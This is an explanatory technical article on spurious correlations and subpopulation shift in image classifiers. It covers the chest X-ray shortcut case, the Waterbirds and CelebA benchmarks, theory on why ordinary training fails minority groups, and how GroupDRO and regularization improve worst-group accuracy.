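# Spurious correlations and subpopulation shift in image classifiers: how ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN compare

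## What are spurious correlations and subpopulation shift?

An image classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign labels such as "cat" or "dog" to pictures. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a label and an image property that has nothing to do with what the label means. Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different kinds of image between training and use. A classifier that depends on a spurious correlation can do well while these proportions stay the same but fail when they change.

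Take a training set of 1,000 pet photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, with most of the cats indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. (The MetaShift photographs, one of twelve datasets that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared, have this pattern.) Sorting the pictures by animal and by place gives four groups:

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 450 | 50 |
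| Dogs | 50 | 450 |

The place is the *spurious attribute*, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. The animal's shape is the *core feature*, which defines the label and predicts it equally well in every setting. A *group* consists of all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the *minority groups* because they break the pattern. Their combined fraction of the training set is the *minority share*, $p$, which here is 100 out of 1,000, or 0.1.

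A classifier could ignore the animal and answer "cat" for every indoor picture and "dog" for every outdoor one. It would be right 90% of the time ($1-p$ in general) on new pictures with the same mix as the training set, but 0% of the time on the minority groups. On a balanced test set, with the four groups in equal numbers, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

Another classifier might use only the animal's shape and get 85% right in every group. On the training mix, the background classifier has the higher *average accuracy* (the fraction of all test images labeled correctly), at 90% versus 85%. Its lead grows as pattern-breaking pictures become rarer, and at $p = 0.01$ it would score 99%. But its *worst-group accuracy* (the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst) is 0%, compared with 85% for the shape classifier. The worst group is usually a minority group, but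 not always. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that the worst group depends on the classifier, whereas the minority groups depend only on the data.

### A case from radiology

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was a strong spurious attribute. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

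The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the two systems. This is less impressive than it looks, because ranking the same X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gives 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, in part from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left and right.

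The Indiana figure is weak evidence on its own, since that test set held only 39 pneumonia cases and the hospitals differed in their patients and in how they labelled images. A controlled experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system and always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled data from the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When they strengthened the correlation between hospital and pneumonia, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on pooled data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

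Some medical datasets have no minority groups. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so $p$ was zero. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers and found that the classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image moved each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 toward the class its new marker came from.

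### Mixtures of groups and the worst case

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the problem a precise form. Each group $g$ has its own distribution $P_g$ of images and labels. The training and test data are mixtures of these same distributions with different weights:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g .$$

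The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to 1. In the pets example, $\alpha_g$ is 0.45 each for indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and 0.05 for each minority group. A balanced test set has $\beta_g = 0.25$ for every group. Subpopulation shift means that $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$ while every $P_g$ stays the same.

The designer of a classifier seldom knows $\beta$ in advance. One cautious response is to choose the classifier $f$ that does best under the least favourable mixture. Let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and let $R_g(f)$ be the expected loss, or *risk*, of $f$ on group $g$. The aim is then

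$$\min_f \; \max_{\beta} \; \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f), \qquad R_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

There are infinitely many mixtures to guard against, but the inner maximum is easy to find. For a fixed classifier, the sum is a weighted average of the group risks. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight sits there. Therefore

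$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \max_g R_g(f),$$

and guarding against every mixture is the same as minimizing the risk of the worst group. With the error rate as the loss, the background classifier's four risks are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Its overall risk is 0.1 on the training mix, 0.5 on a balanced one and 1 in the worst case. The shape classifier's risk is 0.15 under every mixture.

This caution is a disadvantage if the pictures in use have the same mix as the training set, because the background classifier is then the better of the two. It also protects only against changes in the mix of groups that someone has defined, and it assumes that each group's make-up stays fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) drops that assumption and alters the composition of the minority groups, for instance by changing which bird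 species they contain. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method before the alteration, but its performance fell by about 34.7% after it.

### Four types of shift

Spurious correlation is one of four basic types of subpopulation shift that Yang and colleagues define. They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

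$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}} .$$

The core factor is the same in training and in testing, so any trouble must come from the attribute factor or the class factor.

| Type | What the training data look like | Example with pets |
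|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common with one label than overall | Most indoor pictures show cats |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another, whatever the label | Few night pictures of either animal |
| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | 100 cats and 900 dogs |
| Unseen attribute | An attribute value in the test data never occurs in training | No pictures in snow |

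When a label's usual background appears, a spurious correlation inflates the attribute factor and therefore the confidence in that label. Attribute imbalance lowers confidence on images with the rare attribute, and class imbalance lowers it for the rare label. In this formula, the attribute factor equals 1 if the core features fully determine the label, so the background can affect confidence only for images whose core features leave some doubt.

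Yang and colleagues use the term attribute generalization for cases where an attribute value never appears in training. The training data then contain no examples of that value to reweight, so the classifier must rely on the core features. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built tests of this kind from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. Standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases, while people doing a simplified version of the task lost little.

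A *domain*, or environment, is a labelled portion of the data collected under one condition, such as one hospital or one camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes subpopulation shift from *domain generalization* by whether the test domains occur in training. In subpopulation shift they all do, and the usual aim is a low error on the worst domain. In domain generalization the test domains are all new, and the usual aim is a low average error across them. By this standard, the Indiana X-rays tested domain generalization, while the separate scores at Mount Sinai and NIH concerned subpopulation shift.

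Subpopulation shift with unseen attributes is similar to domain generalization. In the definition by Yang and colleagues, the test data contain both familiar and new attribute values, while in domain generalization every test image comes from a new domain. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Santurkar and colleagues call the problem in BREEDS subpopulation shift, even though the training and test data have no subpopulations in common. Real tasks can also combine the two settings. In one *WILDS* dataset of satellite images, the training and test data cover the same regions of the world, but the test images come from later years.

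### Waterbirds and CelebA

The Waterbirds and CelebA datasets dominate research on spurious correlations in images. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. CelebA contains images of celebrity faces. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The group counts below come from *Out of Spuriousity* for Waterbirds and from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) for CelebA.

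| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795 images) | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA (162,770 images) | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

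Waterbirds is much like the pets example, with a minority share of 5%, but it also has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. In CelebA, women make up 94% of the blond faces, while the other faces are split almost evenly between men and women. About three quarters of the women are not blond, so a classifier that used only gender would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond", and the $1-p$ formula does not apply. The risk is to blond men, who are so rare in the data that a classifier can treat a male face as evidence against blond hair, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains.

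Yang and colleagues measure the strength of such correlations by normalized mutual information, $2I(A;Y)/(H(A)+H(Y))$, where $I$ is the information that the attribute and the label share and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. It is 0 when the attribute and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The pet example comes to 0.53, Waterbirds to 0.67 and CelebA to only 0.11, though a classifier can still have a high error rate on one group when the overall correlation is weak.

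That exposure shows up in ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it fitted the training data almost perfectly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. The Waterbirds average is only slightly better than the 95% that a classifier could get from the background alone. The Waterbirds test set places each type of bird equally often on land and on water, to provide enough images of the rare groups, so Sagawa and colleagues calculated the average by reweighting the group accuracies to match the training mix.

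### The five methods

Methods for dealing with these failures differ in the labels they need beyond "cat" and "dog". Some use group labels and others use domain labels, and domains don't always match groups. For example, if 5% of the pictures in one photographer's album break the pattern and 20% of those in another's do, the albums are two domains, and each contains all four groups.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all examples and uses no group or domain labels. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss. The other three methods act on a network's features, which are the numbers it computes from an image before its final decision. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain.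 Correlation alignment (CORAL) adds a penalty when the mean and covariance of the features differ between domains. A class-conditional domain-adversarial network (CDANN) trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the first network to prevent this, so that images of the same class become indistinguishable across domains.

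## Why does ordinary training fail on minority groups?

Ordinary training (ERM) fails on minority groups for two reasons. First, the background sometimes holds information about the label that the core feature lacks. The classifier with the best average accuracy then has to use the background, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Second, ERM also produces classifiers that depend on the background when the core feature determines every label, because of how training chooses among the many classifiers that fit a finite set of examples.

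### When the background adds information

Suppose the animal's shape indicates the right label in only 90% of the pet photographs, because some animals are blurred or half hidden. The background indicates the right label in a fraction $1-p$ of them. Cats and dogs are equally common, and the errors of the two features are independent among cats and among dogs.

When the two features disagree, exactly one of them is right. Take a photograph with a cat-like shape and an outdoor background. If it shows a cat, the shape is right and the background wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times p$. If it shows a dog, the reverse is true, with probability $0.1 \times (1-p)$. The odds in favour of the shape are therefore

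$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.1\,(1-p)} = \frac{9p}{1-p}.$$

| Minority share $p$ | Odds for the shape | Best guess when the features disagree | Average accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.23 | Follow the shape | 90% | 90% |
| 6% | 0.57 | Follow the background | 94% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.09 | Follow the background | 99% | 0% |

The odds equal 1 at $p = 10\%$, where the two features are equally reliable. At $p = 9\%$, switching from shape to background raises average accuracy from 90% to 91% but lowers minority accuracy from 90% to 0%.

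The switch is less abrupt if some photographs are clearer than others. If the shape is right 99% of the time in the clear half of the photographs and 81% in the blurred half, it is still right 90% of the time overall. The best predictor then switches to the background at $p = 1\%$ for clear photographs and at $p = 19\%$ for blurred ones. At $p = 6\%$, it uses the shape in clear photographs and the background in blurred ones, and its minority accuracy is 49.5%.

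A larger training set with the same mix does not change these numbers, but giving the four groups equal weight does. Then $p$ is effectively 50%, the odds for the shape rise to 9, and the best predictor always follows the shape. This is the basic argument for giving minority examples more weight.

A similar trade-off occurs in regression with many input variables. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that dependence on the spurious feature is linked to test loss, so some dependence can improve performance on data with the same mix as the training data.

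This explanation suits tasks such as reading chest X-rays, where the image can leave doubt about the diagnosis. It suits Waterbirds and CelebA less well. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA. The best possible predictor for either dataset would ignore the spurious attribute, yet the ResNet-50 networks described above did badly on the worst group in both.

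### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why ordinary training fails by using deliberately easy tasks. The core features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing. The background takes only two values, is separate from the core features in the input, and is independent of them given the label. In one task, a linear classifier had to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a background value attached to each image. They reversed the correlation between background and label at test time. The stronger the correlation had been in training, the lower the test accuracy.

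They used a *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights $w$ that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i .$$

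ERM leads to the same boundary when a linear classifier can separate the training data and is trained on the standard logistic loss with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. With long enough training, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin solution.

We can see why this boundary might depend on the background by plotting the pet photographs as points on a sheet of paper. The horizontal position shows how cat-like the animal's shape is, with all the dogs on the left and all the cats on the right. The vertical position is $+1$ for indoor pictures and $-1$ for outdoor ones. A vertical line down the middle separates the cats from the dogs perfectly without using the background.

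If all cats had the same shape score and all dogs had the opposite score, the photographs would sit in four piles at the corners of a rectangle. The max-margin boundary would then be the vertical line no matter how unequal the piles were, so a correlation alone is not enough to tilt it.

Real photographs are more spread out. Among 450 indoor cats, a few odd-looking ones will lie close to the line, while the closest of only 50 outdoor cats will probably lie further away. The same is true of the dogs. The vertical line is therefore closer to the nearest majority examples than to the nearest minority ones, and tilting it makes these distances more equal.

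Suppose the nearest majority photographs are 1 unit from the vertical line and the nearest minority photographs are 3 units from it, so the line has a margin of 1. If the shape and the background each have a weight of 0.5 instead, the nearest majority photographs score $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1$, and the nearest minority ones score $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 = 1$. The margin increases to $1/\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 1.41$, so the max-margin boundary tilts by 45 degrees. The tilted boundary misclassifies a new outdoor cat whose shape score is between 0 and 1, which the vertical line would classify correctly.

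Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. They measure it by the ratio $r = \|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight vector that fits the minority examples from the core features alone, and $w_{\text{all}}$ is the smallest that fits all the examples in this way. In their image data, fitting more examples took larger weights, so a small minority means a small $r$. For background values of $\pm 1$ they prove that, apart from small corrections, the weight on the background satisfies

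$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1 .$$

As the minority disappears, $r$ goes to 0 and the lower bound goes to 1. Reversing the background then subtracts about 2 from a margin of about 1, so the prediction is wrong. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound goes to 0 and the classifier ignores the background.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights grow with the number of examples but did not explain why. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain it with extreme value statistics. The largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.8 for 50 draws and 3.5 for 450, so larger groups extend further toward the boundary. If the features are bounded, as in a uniform distribution, large and small groups both approach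 the same limit as they grow, and the max-margin classifier converges to one that ignores the background.

The picture on paper understates how badly a classifier can do on new minority images. If none of the 50 outdoor cats in training had a shape score below 3, few new ones would score below 1. But with hundreds of input features, a classifier can fit the minority training examples using incidental details that do not recur in new images.

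Puli and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 artificial examples with 300 inputs each. One input, the core feature, predicted the label perfectly. Another, the spurious feature, matched the label in 90% of the examples and had ten times the core feature's scale. The other 298 were noise. A linear classifier fitted every training example, but on new data it scored about 90% on the majority and about 30% on the minority. It had used the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise to fit the training examples that broke the pattern. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so it was not overparameterized. Their proof requires a spurious feature of large scale and a minority share below 10%. They also prove that a classifier with the same margin on every example, rather than just a minimum margin, would use only the core feature in this task.

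### Statistical skew

Training always stops after a finite time, and this allows a failure even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues show it with the four piles of identical photographs. Let the shape and background values be $\pm 1$, start both weights at zero, and let gradient descent with very small steps minimize the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. After training time $t$ the weights satisfy

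$$w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{background}} = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big), \qquad w_{\text{shape}} - w_{\text{background}} = \ln(1+2pt).$$

The first sum is the score on majority photographs and the difference is the score on minority ones. Solving for the two weights gives these values of $w_{\text{background}}/w_{\text{shape}}$:

| Training time $t$ | $p = 50\%$ | $p = 10\%$ | $p = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
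| 10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

At first the loss is about the same on every photograph, so each step follows the average of the data. This raises the shape weight at rate 1 and the background weight at rate $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$. Later the loss is small on every photograph and the steps become tiny. The background weight never falls but levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, while the shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. At $p = 1\%$, extending training from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ only reduces the ratio of background weight to shape weight from 0.43 to 0.19.

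The classifier still labels all four piles correctly, but the ratio matters for new photographs with a weaker shape signal. At a ratio of 0.43, the classifier mislabels an outdoor cat whose shape signal is less than 43% of the normal strength. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a *statistical skew*.

The two skews occur together in real training, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of every image in a set, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were 10 for every contradicting one. Duplicates add no new points, so they cannot move the max-margin boundary. But networks trained on the 10-to-1 set still depended more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. This happened with a simple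 network on handwritten digits and with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

### When the core feature is harder to learn

In these linear examples, the shape is as easy to use as the background. In photographs, the shape is probably harder to use, since recognizing an animal means combining many parts of the image. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a simple case of this kind. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither is informative alone. The third value is the spurious feature and matches the label except in the minority.

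LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a two-layer network that trains on fresh examples at every step, which rules out memorization as an explanation. The spurious feature grows exponentially fast at the start. Once the network classifies the majority by a wide margin, little loss remains to drive further learning, so the core feature stays weak. They prove that majority accuracy tends to 100% and minority accuracy to 0% as $d$ grows, even with roughly enough data to learn the core rule if the spurious feature were absent. The proof requires the minority share to shrink toward zero faster than $1/\log d$. For a constant share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

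Experiments on images also link the failure to the order in which networks learn features. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun. Networks learn the spurious feature very early in the first version and later in the second, but before the core feature in both. ERM reached 21.9% worst-group accuracy on the first version and 29.3% on the second, with average accuracies of 96.7% and 96.0%.

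### Model size and memorization

Unequal weights in the average loss are only part of the problem, because giving each group equal weight stops working when the model is large. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They weighted the groups equally by dividing the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set, and then varied the size of the model.

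They trained a small ResNet on CelebA and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features, and trained a linear classifier on these. They also made an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with 100 noisy measurements of the core feature and 100 much cleaner measurements of the spurious one.

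| Data, with groups weighted equally | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | About 55% |

As models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose. The best small models had a worst-group training error of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models had no training error in any group but did badly on new images of blond men and of waterbirds on land.

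These results concern upweighted training, but Sagawa and colleagues also found high worst-group error under plain ERM at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tests plain ERM on more architectures and reports that larger models were no worse for the worst group. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made no significant difference, and networks without pretraining did not improve with size on either dataset. Larger models can therefore cancel the benefit of upweighting minority groups, but size alone does not harm those groups.

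With the artificial data, Sagawa and colleagues could change one property at a time. They first varied the majority fraction, $1-p$. With balanced groups, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. As the majority fraction rose, worst-group error rose for models of all sizes, and large models eventually did worse than small ones. Next they varied the noise in the spurious feature but kept the core feature fixed. Large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious feature was no noisier than the core feature. When they removed the spurious signal altogether, large models were again the best.

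Sagawa and colleagues attribute these patterns to memorization. An overparameterized model can fit any example using its incidental noise, but each example memorized this way requires larger weights. Training favours small weights, and therefore solutions that memorize few examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the minority, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize the examples, across all groups, for which that feature is misleading.

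For linear models with many noise inputs, they turn this into bounds on the size of the weights. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number in the minority groups, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise inputs, and $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$ positive constants. Then, with high probability,

$$\|w_{\text{uses spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{uses core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

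The left-hand bound applies to the best solution that ignores the core feature, and the right-hand bound applies to every solution that ignores the spurious feature. When $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$, the spurious solution has smaller weights. From this, Sagawa and colleagues prove that a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without noise inputs can stay below one quarter. The proof applies only when the minority share is at most 1 in 2,001, far below the 5% in Waterbirds, so it supports the explanation but doesn't account for the measured results. It also assumes that the spurious feature is cleaner than the core feature. They note that this need not hold in real data, where the core feature might be accurate but complex.

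### Why subsampling helped where upweighting failed

The pet photographs illustrate the difference between the two remedies. In a set of 1,000 with $p = 5\%$, each majority group has 475 photographs and each minority group has 25. If the shape is again right 90% of the time, a model that fits every photograph has to memorize about 50 exceptions when it uses the background and about 100 when it uses the shape. Using the background therefore requires less memorization. Upweighting the minority photographs by a factor of 19 would balance the groups in the loss, but it would not change the number of exceptions to either rule.

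*Subsampling* means discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. With 25 photographs left in each group, the background predicts the label with 50 exceptions and the shape with only about 10, so training now favors the shape.

The max-margin formula leads to the same conclusion because it requires a score of at least 1 for every training example, regardless of the example's weight in the loss. Once a linear model can separate the data, upweighted and ordinary training with the logistic loss therefore converge to the same classifier. Subsampling can change the classifier because it removes some of these requirements. Strong regularization can also change it by penalizing large model parameters, which keeps the model from fitting every example. It improved the large upweighted models, and GroupDRO depends on it in large networks.

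Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling on the same data. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the images with upweighting. The two models' average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data.

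Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by ERM, froze its features, and retrained only the final linear classifier on a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds but fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. When they reduced the features to the four directions with the most variation, subsampling still raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA.

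## How does GroupDRO protect the worst group?

GroupDRO keeps every training image but adjusts each group's weight during training. It raises the weight of groups with a high loss and lowers the weight of groups with a low loss, so each step focuses more on the groups the network currently handles worst.

### The objective and the algorithm

Let $\hat L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss on group $g$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. GroupDRO minimizes the largest of these losses:

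$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The weights $q_g$ on the right are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equivalent, as with the mixtures of groups earlier, but the right-hand one is easier to train with because the weights can change gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings.

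Their own algorithm repeats five steps, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists in full:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ of the current network on that example.
3. Raise the group's weight: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
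5. Change the network's parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. In practice each step uses a batch of examples, and a pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. If the weights $q$ stayed equal, the algorithm would be the same as fixed upweighting, because step 1 already draws equally from every group. GroupDRO adds the adjustment in steps 3 and 4.

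The adjustment is easiest to follow when one step covers all the groups at once, as in the version that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse. Take two groups with losses of 0.2 and 2.0, equal starting weights of 0.5, and $\eta_q = 0.5$. The exponential update gives

$$0.5\,e^{0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.553, \qquad 0.5\,e^{0.5 \times 2.0} = 1.359 .$$

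These add up to 1.912, and dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.289 and 0.711. The parameters then move by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\,\big(0.289\,\nabla \hat L_1 + 0.711\,\nabla \hat L_2\big),$$

so the second group counts about two and a half times as much as the first. If the losses never changed, four more updates would bring its weight to 0.989. But training on the second group normally lowers its loss, and once that loss drops below the first group's, the weight starts to move back. The process can settle where the two losses are equal. If the second group remains harder no matter how much weight it has, it ends up with nearly all of it.

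Sampling one group at a time makes the group weights fluctuate more. A draw from the second group would raise its weight to 0.731, but a draw from the first group would raise that group's weight to 0.525, even though its loss is lower. Over many draws, the group with the higher loss still gains weight.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss must also lie between 0 and $B_\ell$, its slope must not exceed $B_\nabla$, and the parameters must stay in a convex set where their norm is at most $B_\Theta$. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss, at the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, exceeds the lowest value possible. With $m$ groups,

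$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}} .$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, and keeping it constant when the number of groups doubles takes slightly more than four times as many. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) gives algorithms with better convergence rates.

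A linear classifier on fixed features can satisfy the convexity condition, but a deep network such as ResNet-50 doesn't, so the evidence that the algorithm works for deep networks is experimental. Theory beyond the convex case is at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), for example, proves convergence for a single neuron. The bound also applies to the loss on the data the algorithm samples from, which in practice is the set of training images, and a low loss on those may not carry over to new images.

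### Why GroupDRO needs regularization

If a network fits every training example with zero loss, its average loss and worst-group loss are both zero, so it minimizes both the ERM and GroupDRO objectives. As the losses approach zero during GroupDRO training, the factors $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$ approach 1, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients that would update the network vanish.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this with pretrained ResNet-50 networks under three training regimes. The standard regime used the usual $L_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda = 0.0001$, and ran for 300 passes through Waterbirds or 50 through CelebA. The second raised $\lambda$ to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third returned to the usual penalty but stopped after a single pass. These are the test accuracies in percent:

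| Dataset | Training regime | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, GroupDRO | Average, ERM | Average, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| | One pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| | One pass | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |

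On CelebA with standard training, ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. GroupDRO had reached 100% training accuracy in every group, so the problem was entirely a failure to generalize. The strong penalty lowered GroupDRO's worst-group training accuracy to 93.4% but raised its worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%, narrowing the gap from 59 points to 7.

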